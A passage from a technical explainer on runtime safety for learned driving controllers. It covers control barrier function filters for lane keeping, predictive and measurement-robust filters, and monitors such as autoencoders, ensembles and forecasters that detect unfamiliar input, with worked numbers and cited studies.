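The simplest guards of this kind check written rules. *Assuring the Safety of End-to-End Learning-Based Autonomous Driving through Runtime Monitoring* (Grieser, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model vehicle whose network turned lidar measurements into steering angles and drive torques. The network learned from recordings of a person driving the vehicle by remote control, so the safety rules were only implicit in its training examples. The team therefore added a component that checks for violations of predefined rules and then selects a strategy for bringing the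 vehicle into a safe state.

Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*, tested such rules, though only for speed control. Their networks kept a simulated car about two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Two rules, which they call safety cages, set a minimum amount of braking. One uses the time headway, the gap divided by the car's own speed, and the other uses the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If two cars drive 15 m apart at a steady 30 m/s, the time-to-collision rule does not trigger because the gap is not closing. But the headway is only half a second, which is too short if the front car brakes hard.

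A deliberately weak network, with a single layer of ten hidden units, crashed six times in ten hours of simulated driving. It crashed because it began to accelerate when the car in front made an emergency stop, a situation missing from its training data. With safety cages overriding its commands, it had no crashes in ten hours. The cages overrode 360 commands, for a total of 14.4 seconds. A larger network needed no interventions. After further training on the cages' corrections, much as DAgger trains on an expert's corrections, the weak network needed 198 interventions.

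Steering is harder to restrict than braking because steering away from one lane line takes the car towards the other. Stronger braking usually reduces the risk of hitting the car in front, so the software can take the stronger of two braking commands.

A rule based only on the car's present motion can also react too late. Suppose the example car is travelling at 20 m/s on a straight road, with its left side 0.5 m from the line and drifting towards it at 0.4 m/s. At that drift speed it would reach the line in 1.25 seconds, so a rule that requires at least one second would not intervene. If the network now steers 0.5° to the left, the drift speeds up and the car reaches the line in 0.62 seconds. The rule therefore has to account for the command's effect.

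### A barrier function for the lane line

A control barrier function measures the remaining safety margin. A safety filter based on it passes only commands that keep this margin from shrinking too quickly. For a lane line, the margin is the distance d between the side of the car and the line. Let u be the speed at which the car drifts towards the line and a its sideways acceleration in that direction. The distance d then falls at the rate u, and u rises at the rate a. Steering affects the distance only through the drift speed, so the derivation takes two steps:

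1. Require the drift speed per second to be at most twice the distance, u ≤ 2d, so that the car has to slow its drift as it nears the line. The difference s = 2d − u must therefore stay at or above zero.
2. Require s to fall no faster than 2s per second. Its rate of change is −2u − a, which gives −2u − a + 2 · (2d − u) ≥ 0.

Solving for the acceleration gives

a ≤ 4d − 4u

The two factors of 2 are the filter's gains. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) gives the general version of this condition. If the car starts with u ≤ 2d and every command satisfies the inequality, the car never crosses the line. This guarantee assumes the steering can supply whatever acceleration the condition requires.

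With d = 0.5 m and u = 0.4 m/s, the limit is 2.0 − 1.6 = 0.4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the bicycle model converts this to a steering angle of 0.15°, so the filter replaces the network's 0.5° with 0.15°. If the network keeps outputting 0.5°, the filter has to change its correction as the car moves.

| Time | Distance to the line | Drift speed | Steering angle after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.50 m | 0.40 m/s | 0.15° left |
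| 0.5 s | 0.29 m | 0.37 m/s | 0.11° right |
| 1 s | 0.15 m | 0.22 m/s | 0.10° right |
| 2 s | 0.03 m | 0.05 m/s | 0.03° right |

The car comes very close to the line but never crosses it. Because the filter intervenes early, the car's lateral acceleration away from the line never exceeds about 0.3 m/s². The filter does not return the car to the middle of the lane, which remains the network's task.

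The same inequality, with left and right swapped, keeps the car from crossing the right-hand line. In a 3.5 m lane, the two conditions cannot conflict, because the accelerations that satisfy both always span 6.8 m/s², four times the 1.7 m of free space. When the car is centred and not drifting, the filter allows up to 3.4 m/s² in either direction, so it does not interfere with ordinary commands.

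In a bend, the filter uses the car's motion relative to the lane, as the earlier lane rule does. If the network steers straight ahead at 20 m/s in the bend of 600 m radius, the car accelerates towards the outer line at 0.67 m/s². The filter begins to add steering after 0.75 seconds, when the car is still 0.66 m from the line.

### When no permitted command is enough

Suppose the car is 0.3 m from the line and drifting towards it at 1.5 m/s. The formula gives 1.2 − 6.0 = −4.8, so the car would have to accelerate away from the line at 4.8 m/s². If lateral acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², no permitted command satisfies the condition.

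The network cannot easily cause this situation if the filter runs from the start and the steering responds at once. Even if the network persistently commands a hard left from the lane centre, steering back would require only about 0.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration. However, a gust of wind, a camera that detects the line late, or a driver who lets go of the wheel during a drift could cause it.

Here the drift speed is far above 2d, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Even if the steering could supply 4.8 m/s², following the formula would take the car 8 cm over the line, because the commanded acceleration falls as the drift slows. A constant 3.75 m/s² away from the line would stop the drift exactly at the line. At the permitted 3 m/s², the car crosses the line by 7.5 cm. If the jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also applies and the wheels start from straight ahead, it crosses by 48 cm.

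A designer must therefore decide in advance what the filter does when its condition has no solution. Steering away as hard as the limits permit is a reasonable default if the neighbouring side of the lane is free. Allowing more than 3 m/s² in an emergency would keep the car closer to its lane, but a false lane measurement could then cause a sharper swerve. Braking barely helps in the 0.2 seconds before the car reaches the line.

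The formula can also have no solution even when the car can still stay in its lane. If the car is 0.3 m from the line and drifting toward it at 1.2 m/s, the formula requires an acceleration of 3.6 m/s² away from the line. But a steady 3 m/s² stops the drift 6 cm before the line if the steering can supply it at once.

### A steering filter on a simulated racing car

In *Neural Process-Based Reactive Controller for Autonomous Racing*, Hunter and Enyioha (2026) tested a barrier filter on a learned steering controller in simulation. The network imitates a program that steers a small racing car towards the widest gap in its lidar scan. A fixed rule sets the speed at 5 m/s for steering angles up to 5°, 3 m/s up to 10° and 1.5 m/s beyond that.

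The filter uses the shortest distance r in a 270° lidar scan and the angle φ between that direction and the car's heading. With speed v, wheelbase L, a safety distance m of at most 0.1 m and a gain α, the steering angle δ has to satisfy

−v · cos(φ) + (v/L) · r · sin(φ) · δ + α · (r − m) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the car approaches the nearest point, and the second is the modeled effect of steering. The third term allows a faster approach when the wall is further away. Software then picks the steering angle closest to the network's output that satisfies the condition. This takes about 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 3.4 milliseconds for the network's control loop.

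If the nearest wall is straight ahead, sin(φ) is zero and the steering term disappears. If the car is also approaching too fast, no steering angle can satisfy the condition, and the filter cannot brake. The formula also assumes steering changes the distance immediately. On a real car, turning the wheels first changes the direction of travel, and only then does the distance to a fixed point change in response to the steering.

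Hunter and Enyioha acknowledge that the usual guarantee of staying inside a safe set does not apply, because their condition uses lidar readings instead of the car's full state. They claim only a "local, instantaneous safety guarantee". On a track that the network had not trained on, the car collided twice in five laps without the filter and once in five laps with it, while the average time rose from 40.4 to 40.6 seconds. This sample is too small to establish an improvement, but it shows that the filtered car could still collide.

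### Letting the network choose the gains

Fixed gains can make a filter too strict in one situation and too permissive in another. With two equal gains k, the lane condition becomes a ≤ k²d − 2ku. In the first worked case, with the car 0.5 m from the line and drifting at 0.4 m/s, the choice of k decides how the filter reacts to the same request:

| Gain | Result of the formula | Effect on the request for 0.5° left |
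|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 m/s² | The car steers 0.12° right |
| 2 | 0.4 m/s² | The filter reduces it to 0.15° left |
| 4 | 4.8 m/s² | The request passes unchanged |

A high gain leaves more freedom at first but requires harder steering later. With gains of 4, a car 0.3 m from the line may drift toward it at 1.2 m/s, but the formula then requires the car to accelerate away from the line at 4.8 m/s², which exceeds the limit.

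BarrierNet, the differentiable barrier layer, lets the network compute the gains from its sensor input. The layer finds the command closest to the one the network proposes that satisfies the barrier condition. Training can propagate the error back through this calculation, so the network learns the gains and the proposed command together. Suppose a recorded driver in the first worked case still accelerates towards the line at 0.4 m/s². With gains of 1, the layer cannot reproduce this acceleration, so training raises the gains towards 2, the smallest value that allows it. Xiao and colleagues, who developed the layer, also applied it to driving from camera images.

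Training therefore makes the filter less conservative where the recorded drivers were less conservative, whether or not their driving was safe. The gains also change from moment to moment, and a sudden drop can put the car outside the range that the guarantee covers. For example, at 0.5 m from the line, a drift speed of 1 m/s satisfies the starting condition for gains of 4 but not for gains of 1. Although the gains come from the camera image, the distance in the formula still has to be correct.

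### Planning an escape before passing the command

A predictive safety filter checks a whole sequence of future commands. Wabersich and Zeilinger set out this approach for learned controllers in 2021. For steering, it works as follows:

1. Take the network's command as the first step of a plan.
2. Search for further commands that keep the predicted car within every limit and bring it to a state that a simple controller can keep safe, such as driving parallel to the lane line.
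3. If such a plan exists, pass the command. Otherwise, find a safe plan whose first command is as close as possible to the network's.
4. Carry out the first command, then repeat the search with new measurements. If the search fails, continue with the previous plan.

The final step gives the filter a fallback when it cannot find a new plan, provided the car behaves as the model predicts. The search can also find solutions that the barrier formula misses. For example, when the car is 0.3 m from the line and drifting toward it at 1.2 m/s, no permitted acceleration satisfies the barrier condition. If the steering responds immediately, a filter that plans in 0.1-second steps can still safely choose any acceleration between 1.4 and 3 m/s² away from the line for the first step, as long as the car then steers fully away.

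In the first worked case, the predictive filter would pass the 0.5° command that the barrier filter reduces to 0.15°. If its model left out the steering motor's limits, it could let the command continue for 0.47 seconds, until the car was 0.17 m from the line, and then plan to steer away at 3 m/s². The car could not carry out that plan, because the reversal changes the lateral acceleration by 4.3 m/s², which takes 0.86 seconds under the jerk limit. A filter whose model includes this limit has to begin the reversal after 0.13 seconds, with 0.44 m left.

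A controller that plans several steps ahead is not necessarily a safety filter. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, place a predictive controller after a network that outputs waypoints and a map of obstacles. The controller balances closeness to the waypoints against penalties for approaching obstacles, which are larger for cyclists and pedestrians. Only the vehicle model and the bounds on the vehicle's commands and motion are hard constraints, so a collision incurs a high penalty but is not ruled out.

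The controller also gives more weight to avoiding obstacles and less to following the path at junctions. As the network's estimate that the car is on an ordinary stretch of road falls from 1 to 0, the obstacle penalty triples and the weight on following the path falls to a third of its value. This lets the car leave a poor path to avoid an obstacle. But the same network supplies the path, the obstacle map and the estimate, so one perception error can affect all three.

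### Adjusting the margin to the network's confidence

A cautious filter is likely to slow a good network, while a permissive one lets a bad network approach the limit. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) proposes adjusting the filter's caution according to how familiar the current input is. In the paper's simulated racing car, a second network reconstructs the lidar scan. Scans unlike those from training produce larger reconstruction errors, which indicate lower confidence.

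The filter checks three emergency manoeuvres, which brake the car to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right, and uses the largest clearance that any of them would leave. A setting γ limits the share of this clearance that the car can use up in one step. With one metre of clearance, γ = 0.08 requires at least 0.92 m after the next step, while γ = 0.55 requires only 0.45 m. The filter lowers γ towards 0.08 as confidence falls.

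The driving network was trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners. Borquez and Fisac tested it on sharper corners in both directions, at friction coefficients of 1.05 and 0.6. The filter's calculations used 1.05 in both cases. Each cell in the table covers 60 laps.

| Filter | Crashes at friction 1.05 | Mean lap time | Crashes at friction 0.6 | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | no completed laps |
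| Fixed at 0.08 | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Fixed at 0.55 | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

The fixed cautious setting also prevented every crash, so almost all the safety benefit comes from having a suitable filter. Adjusting the setting by confidence saved about half a second to a second per lap. The lidar network cannot measure friction. Its confidence fell at the sharp corners, where low friction mattered most, because their shape was unfamiliar. On a familiar bend after rain, its confidence could stay high and leave the filter at its permissive setting. Borquez and Fisac describe the results as preliminary.

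### Allowing for errors in the measured lane

All these filters can enforce the wrong limit if they misjudge the scene. A measurement-robust filter therefore requires its condition to hold for a range of possible positions. Suppose the lane measurement can be wrong by 0.2 m and the drift speed by 0.1 m/s. In the worst case, the car is closer to the line than measured and drifting faster, so the lane condition becomes

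a ≤ 4 · (d − 0.2) − 4 · (u + 0.1)

This lowers the limit by 1.2 m/s². In the first worked case, the filter now requires an acceleration of 0.8 m/s² away from the line, where it previously permitted 0.4 m/s² towards it. Larger uncertainty narrows the range of permitted commands further. In a 3.5 m lane, if the car's estimated position can be wrong by 0.85 m in either direction, no command satisfies the conditions for both lines, even if the drift speed is known exactly.

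Obstacles are also difficult because the safe direction to steer may depend on the car's exact position. If an obstacle could be slightly left or slightly right of the car's path, a filter that needs one command to suit every possible position may delay steering around it. Rober, Jia and How (2026) report in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* that earlier filters of this type were slow to steer to one side. Filters that subtract a safety allowance from the condition at the estimated position were faster but allowed more collisions as the estimation error grew. The original measurement-robust barrier function gives a strong guarantee, but a valid function may be difficult or impossible to find when errors are large.

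The compromise takes the worst case over all possible positions for the vehicle's motion without any command, but calculates the effect of steering only at the estimated position. A check afterward can confirm whether the chosen command is safe for every possible position. For the lane condition, calculating the steering effect at one position is enough, because the same acceleration changes the drift speed equally wherever the line is. Near an obstacle, the check can fail. A second version uses a network to estimate the necessary allowance, which is faster but has no formal guarantee.

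Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor, running 1,000 flights for each filter at each error level. At the larger of the two reported error levels, the quadrotor collided in 17.7 percent of flights using an ordinary barrier filter and 15.7 percent using an earlier robust filter. It had no collisions using either of the new versions, which took 2.27 and 0.57 milliseconds per step, compared with 45 milliseconds for a filter that fully considers every possible position.

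They also tested the learned version on a four-legged robot that underestimated the distance it had travelled by up to 18 percent, and they added a further 15 cm error. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten trials with the learned version and in seven with an ordinary filter. These results support the method, but none of the tests used a car, and the filters were given a bound on the error. If a car mistakes something else for a lane line, such as the tar seam in the earlier example, the error can exceed any such bound, so the car still needs a second source of measurements or an alarm for unfamiliar input.

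### Filters on a road they do not model correctly

Road grip is hard to account for because it can change without any visible sign. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that takes an assumed friction value as an input and was tested on a full-size electric car. A network estimates how far from the track edge the car can stay over the next 12 seconds, given the filter's best possible response to the worst disturbances. The filter compares 129 candidate commands and, among those that keep this estimate high enough, chooses the one closest to the driver's command. If none do, a separately trained recovery controller takes over.

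On a closed test area, a professional driver tried to force the car out of its corridor at up to 20.8 m/s. The filter kept the car inside in every session. It changed the command 84.1 percent of the time while the car was moving, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way. It intervened 99 percent of the time at the edge of the estimated safe range and 15 percent of the time in the safest tenth of situations. Such frequent correction was appropriate because the driver was deliberately trying to leave the corridor. With a normal steering network, the same rate would mean that the filter was doing most of the steering. Simulated tests with a badly tuned controller produced similar rates.

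Sahin and colleagues define containment by the car's centre of gravity. A car 1.8 m wide could therefore have its side 0.9 m outside the corridor and still count as contained. They also treat the learned estimate as an uncertified approximation, so the successful sessions provide evidence from testing but not a proof.

In simulation, the filter could fail when the road's grip differed from the value it assumed. With a true friction coefficient of 0.92, it kept the car in its corridor if the assumed value was off by no more than about 0.10. With an error of 0.20, the car left the corridor in 40 percent of runs when the assumed value was too low and 43 percent when it was too high. With a true coefficient of 0.72, the car left the corridor in 73 percent of runs when the assumed value was 0.20 too high and 17 percent when it was 0.20 too low. Underestimating grip is therefore safer on a slippery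 road, but the filter can still choose commands that take the car out of its corridor.

These tests took place near the limit of tyre grip. Within the 3 m/s² limit on a dry motorway, the example car has much more grip in reserve, so a friction error of 0.20 should matter less. That reserve disappears on a slippery road. The real-car tests do not show how the filter would behave there, because they used only dry pavement and assumed friction values of 0.80 to 1.00.

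### Filters that create a new problem

A filter can enforce its own condition while some other part of the car's motion becomes unstable. Choi and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple mathematical system with three variables, which the original controller brings to rest. Adding a barrier filter keeps the first variable from becoming negative, but in one version of the system the third variable then grows without limit. In another version that differs in one parameter, the same filter is harmless.

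The second example is a pole balanced on a moving cart. The filter keeps the pole within 60° of upright, but the cart drifts away. A control law that also stabilises the cart solves the problem with gains of 10 but not with gains of 2. A stability requirement added to a filter can conflict with the safety condition or work only if the gains are high enough.

In the lane filter derived above, distance and drift speed describe all of the car's sideways motion, because the bicycle model assumes no tyre slip. A real car can also slide, and rotate at a rate that the steering angle alone does not determine. A filter that constrains only the distance to the lane line could therefore contribute to a skid while meeting that constraint. When the tyres are near their grip limit, the filter should also limit slip and rotation, which the eight-number vehicle model of Sahin and colleagues makes possible.

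Retraining the network can also make a previously effective safety monitor work less well. *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors* describes simulated tests in which further training made the controller's behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe.

Retraining can reduce a steering network's errors without making the car safer, because it may mainly remove errors that the guard checking the network's commands would have caught anyway. Suppose a network makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the guard catches 90, leaving 10. After retraining, the network makes only 40 over the same distance, but the guard catches just 25, leaving 15. Engineers therefore have to test the network and its guard together after each round of training.

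### Choosing between a learned path and a rule-based path

Some production designs compute a complete second path instead of correcting a single command. In the NVIDIA system described earlier, an arbitration layer chooses between a path from a conventional driving system and one from a learned model. According to 日経ビジネス電子版, NVIDIA compresses the learned model from 34 billion parameters to about 2 billion for use in the car. A PwC consultant said at the same industry summit that most developers now combine a learned model with rule-based software that handles safety constraints.

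NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes an architecture with diverse and redundant computing hardware, sensors and software. It recommends adding guardrails and reliable uncertainty estimates to learned driving models. Halos, the safety system NVIDIA announced in March 2025, includes an algorithmic safety layer.

A second path gives the car an alternative when the first is unsafe, provided the layer chooses one path instead of averaging the two.

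The layer also has to avoid switching paths too late. Suppose the example car is 60 m from the parked trailer at 30 m/s and has to move 1.9 m sideways to pass it on either side. Passing on the left takes a steady 0.95 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the layer switches to the right-hand path after one second, the car is already 0.5 m to the left and still moving that way, so it needs about 6.7 m/s² to the right, more than twice the normal limit. The layer should therefore check both that a path is clear and that the car can still reach it from its present position and motion.

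The second path adds less protection if both systems tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose the learned path is dangerous in one situation in 1,000 and the layer misses one dangerous path in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 situations. If half of the dangerous paths come from a camera error that also misleads the conventional system and the layer, the rate rises to about one in 2,000. Separate software adds little protection against such errors unless it also has a separate way of sensing the road.

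## Detecting unfamiliar input and handing over control

A steering command can pass every check on its size, its rate of change and its effect on the car's path, even when the network had no sound basis for it. In thick fog, for example, the network may keep producing small, smooth steering angles that have little to do with the road. A monitor is meant to detect such cases. The driver or a simpler controller must then take over, or the car must make a controlled stop. The monitor's alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time for this response and is rarely false.

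### Rebuilding the camera image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. After training on normal driving only, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly. Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, turned this into a monitor called SelfOracle:

1. Train the autoencoder on images from normal drives.
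2. For each image, compute the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.
3. Fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve without negative values, to these errors.
4. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and find the error that normal images exceed at that rate. This error is the threshold.
5. On the road, average the errors of the last few frames and raise an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.

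In one example, the fitted curve has a mean error of 0.038. One in 100 normal images exceeds an error of 0.065, and one in 10,000 exceeds 0.086.

The team tested SelfOracle in Udacity's driving simulator with three steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, on three tracks at up to 30 mph (13 m/s). All three networks could drive several laps without failure in normal conditions. The team then added darkness, rain, snow or fog that grew and faded over a minute. An alarm counted as a successful prediction only if it fell in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The best autoencoder at the looser setting achieved the following:

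| Chosen false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms in normal conditions | False alarms in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% of windows | 11.9% of windows |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% of windows | 5.2% of windows |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent alongside the 77 percent, but its detailed results give 4.6 percent. With three-second windows, the higher rate means about one false alarm a minute in normal driving. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses almost half of the failures. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each image with stored training images, predicted only 33 percent of failures at the looser setting.

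Predictions made six seconds before a failure were almost as good as those made closer to it. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the bad weather lasted for most of each test drive. The alarm may have responded to the weather in general rather than to the approaching failure.

The reconstruction error also averages over the whole image, so it can miss a small detail that matters. If a tar seam that looks like a lane line covers 1 percent of the image, and the autoencoder gets those pixels wrong by half the brightness range, the error rises only from 0.038 to 0.041, far below the threshold. The autoencoder also has no connection to the steering network, so it cannot detect a badly trained network that steers wrongly on familiar roads. Reconstruction error is still used, for example in Borquez and Fisac's 2026 filter.

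### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Another approach measures how unsure the steering network itself is. In a deep ensemble, engineers train several copies of the network on the same data from different random starting weights. The copies learn similar answers where the data is plentiful, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Suppose five copies produce these steering angles for the example car in the 600 m bend:

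| Scene | Outputs of the five networks | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 0.25°, 0.26°, 0.27°, 0.26°, 0.25° | 0.258° | 0.007° |
| Strong glare | 0.10°, 0.45°, 0.26°, −0.05°, 0.53° | 0.258° | 0.21° |

The mean command is correct and identical in both scenes, so no check on the command would distinguish them. But the spread is almost 30 times as large in the glare.

Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty with only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units during training to reduce overfitting. If it stays on while the car drives, the network gives a slightly different steering angle for the same image on each pass, and the spread of these angles serves as the uncertainty estimate.

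*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested both methods on DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. The tests covered more than 70 simulations with over 250 failures, some caused by weather and others by faults deliberately put into the network. As with SelfOracle, the threshold came from normal driving. Both methods predicted most failures several seconds ahead. They detected 6 to 15 percent more failures than SelfOracle and a monitor based on attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the network.

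The ensemble detected most failures without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks. Its best score was 94 percent on a measure that gives missed failures much more weight than false alarms. If there were no false alarms, that score would mean it detected about 93 percent of failures. But a system that raises no false alarms in a few dozen short simulations could still raise several a day on the road.

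Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. At the parked trailer, half of the drivers steered 4° to the left and half steered 4° to the right, so every network trained with the squared error learns to steer straight ahead. Their disagreement is close to zero, although the command is dangerous.

A network that predicts its own variance can detect this case. It outputs an angle f and a standard deviation s, and training minimises

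(y − f)² / (2s²) + ln(s)

where y is the driver's angle. A large s reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. With labels of +4° and −4°, the loss is smallest at f = 0° and s = 4°, so the network steers at the trailer but also reports a very large uncertainty. In an unfamiliar scene, however, s is just another output without training data behind it and can be wrongly small. Predicted variance is therefore better suited to conflicting labels, and disagreement to missing data. An ensemble whose members each predict a variance covers both, but five networks need five times the computing. That is cheap for a small network such as DAVE-2 and expensive for a driving model with billions of parameters.

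### Forecasting the car's position

An unfamiliar image may be harmless, and a familiar one may precede a crash. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, therefore predict the quantity that matters for safety, in this case the car's distance from the centre of its track:

1. Each second, a forecasting network receives the last three seconds of measured offsets and steering outputs, together with fixed information such as the type of weather.
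2. It predicts a range of possible offsets for each of the next three seconds.
3. Software picks a cautious value from each range, for example one that the true offset should exceed only once in 200 cases.
4. If any of the three values reaches the safety limit, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the example car has 0.9 m of free space on each side when centred, and is now 0.3 m off centre. If the median forecast puts it 0.7 m off centre in three seconds but the cautious value is 1.1 m, the monitor raises an alarm because 1.1 m exceeds the free space, even though the car will probably stay in its lane.

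The driving test used DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator again, with a limit of 5 m from the centre of a wide track. The best of four forecasting networks gave these results:

| Forecast value used | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 63% | 88% |
| Exceeded once in 20 cases | 92% | 71% |
| Exceeded once in 200 cases | 98.5% | 60.5% |

At its most cautious setting, the monitor missed very few violations, but two in five of its alarms were false. It forecasts three seconds ahead, and a violation can occur at any point in that time, so some warnings come only about a second before the violation. That is too late on a motorway, where a wrong command within the steering limits can take a car to the lane line in about a second.

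The dataset was also small, with about 51 minutes of driving, and the forecaster was trained on earlier parts of the same drives it was tested on. In a larger test, with 1,996 simulated runs of a taxiing aircraft, a forecaster of the same type predicted nearly every departure from the permitted strip, and 92 percent of its alarms were correct. More data probably explains part of the difference. Predictions of violations were generally less accurate when the forecaster looked 12 seconds ahead instead of three.

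Unlike an autoencoder, a forecaster needs recordings of failures, which for a car means collecting them in a simulator. It also needs the car's true offset during driving. Sharifi and colleagues suggest measuring this with satellite positioning, which doesn't depend on the steering network's camera.

In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the learned forecast with calculated bounds. Their monitor runs alongside the controller and computes upper and lower bounds on the car's current state. These bounds provably contain the true state if the starting state and the inputs stay within known limits. They demonstrated the monitor on a simulated lateral control system. The network in their model receives the car's state instead of a camera image, so the proof does not cover misleading images.

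The tests of the three learned monitors are easy to compare because they all used DAVE-2 in the same simulator. But Stocco is an author of all three papers, and none tested a real car, so the evidence covers a narrow range of conditions.

### How often the alarm is wrong

A false-alarm rate that seems low per frame can be intolerable in a car. At 20 frames a second, one false alarm per 10,000 frames means one about every 8.3 minutes. Reducing that to one every ten hours of driving requires a rate of one per 720,000 frames.

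Most alarms are also false if real failures are rare. Suppose the network fails once in 100 hours and the monitor detects 77 percent of failures. A false alarm every 8.3 minutes adds up to about 720 in the same 100 hours, so only about one alarm in 900 is genuine. A driver will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them to one in 58 days of continuous driving, with a delay of only a twentieth of a second. In reality, a low sun or a dirty lens affects many frames in succession. Suppose each falsely suspicious frame has a 90 percent chance of leading to another. The same one frame in 10,000 then comes in runs of ten on average, and the trade-off is much less favourable:

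| Suspicious frames required in a row | Added delay | Distance at 30 m/s | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 1.4 hours |
| 10 | 0.45 s | 14 m | 3.6 hours |
| 20 | 0.95 s | 29 m | 10 hours |
| 40 | 1.95 s | 59 m | 85 hours |

SelfOracle's moving average involves a similar trade-off but reacts faster to strong signals. Suppose the average covers ten frames, the normal error is 0.038 and the threshold is 0.065. A single frame with an error of 0.20 raises the average to only 0.054, which is below the threshold. If the car enters fog and every frame has an error of 0.10, the average passes the threshold at the fifth frame, 0.2 seconds after the first. If the error jumps to 0.40, the average passes the threshold at the first frame.

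Smoothing works best when the warning comes several seconds ahead. A delay of one second matters little if fog thickens gradually, but it uses up all the available time if the network suddenly starts following a false lane line.

### Retraining can weaken the monitor

The simulated tests in *Impact of machine learning on safety monitors*, mentioned earlier, show how much less effective a monitor can become when its network improves. The researchers saved five versions of a driving network as it learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA, and ran each one in 2,400 test scenarios until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the runs with a monitor that used lidar to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. The second and fifth versions compared as follows in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

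| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Further training cut the network's own crash rate by 26 percent, yet the complete vehicle crashed 18 percent more often. The crashes that training eliminated were mostly ones that the monitor's braking would have prevented. The share of crashes that the monitor missed rose from 25 to 40 percent, a factor of 1.6, while the network's crash rate fell by a factor of only 1.35. The vehicle becomes less safe whenever the missed share rises by a larger factor than the network's crash rate falls.

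Averaged over all traffic levels, the fifth version with its monitor crashed 0.174 times per km. An engineer who assumed the monitor was still as effective as it was with the second version would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 percent too low.

These networks were far worse than any car on the road. The researchers present the result as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. They also enabled the brakes only in the last two seconds before a crash, so a false alarm could not cause an accident in their test.

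The same mechanism can affect an alarm for unfamiliar input. If engineers retrain the steering network on the foggy scenes that set off the alarm, the network makes fewer mistakes in fog, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes occur in scenes that look familiar, where the alarm stays silent. The monitor also becomes outdated. An autoencoder never trained on fog will keep raising alarms in fog that the network can now handle, and a forecaster will keep predicting the old network's errors. The team therefore has to update the monitor and reset its threshold before it tests the network and monitor together. If the new pair does worse than the old one, the car should keep the old pair, even if the new network is better on its own.

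### Who or what takes over

The alarm must leave enough time for the fallback. SelfOracle was tested with more than four seconds of warning, and there was some evidence that it could give six. The forecasting monitor predicted three seconds ahead. The table compares three and six seconds of warning with the time each fallback needs at 30 m/s.

| Fallback | Time needed | With 3 s of warning | With 6 s of warning |
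|---|---|---|---|
| Driver starts to steer after a warning | About 0.7 s | Enough | Enough |
| Distracted driver's attention returns to the road | Around 10 s | Too short | Too short |
| Simpler controller that is already running | A few tenths of a second | Enough | Enough |
| Stop at 3 m/s² | 10 s | Car still at 21 m/s | Car still at 12 m/s |

The two figures for the driver come from the studies that Becker and colleagues cite. They differ because a person can move the wheel before understanding the situation. Sharifi and colleagues use a minimum of three seconds, which lies between the two figures, for a person to take over at 30 mph.

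The warning times come from simulated driving at up to 30 mph and may be shorter on a motorway. If a monitor responds to something at a fixed place, such as a fog bank, a six-second warning at 30 mph is equivalent to 80 m of road, which the example car covers in 2.7 seconds.

A controller must keep steering the car until the fallback is ready. Switching the network off at the moment of the alarm is dangerous in a bend, because the wheels may straighten and the car would soon leave its lane. If no other controller is available, the network should keep steering within tight limits until the driver has clearly taken hold of the wheel.

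A simpler controller is the only fallback in the table that is fast enough when the driver is inattentive. It might only follow the lane, using lidar or a map. It has to run all the time so that it can take over quickly, and it needs a different source for the lane's position from the one that has just failed. It also has to take over early enough to keep the car in its lane. If the car is 0.3 m from the line and drifting towards it at 1.2 m/s, a switch that takes 0.3 seconds is too late, because the car moves 0.36 m in that time. The simpler controller can then steer for the ten seconds the driver needs to take over, or until the car stops.

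### When stopping is itself a hazard

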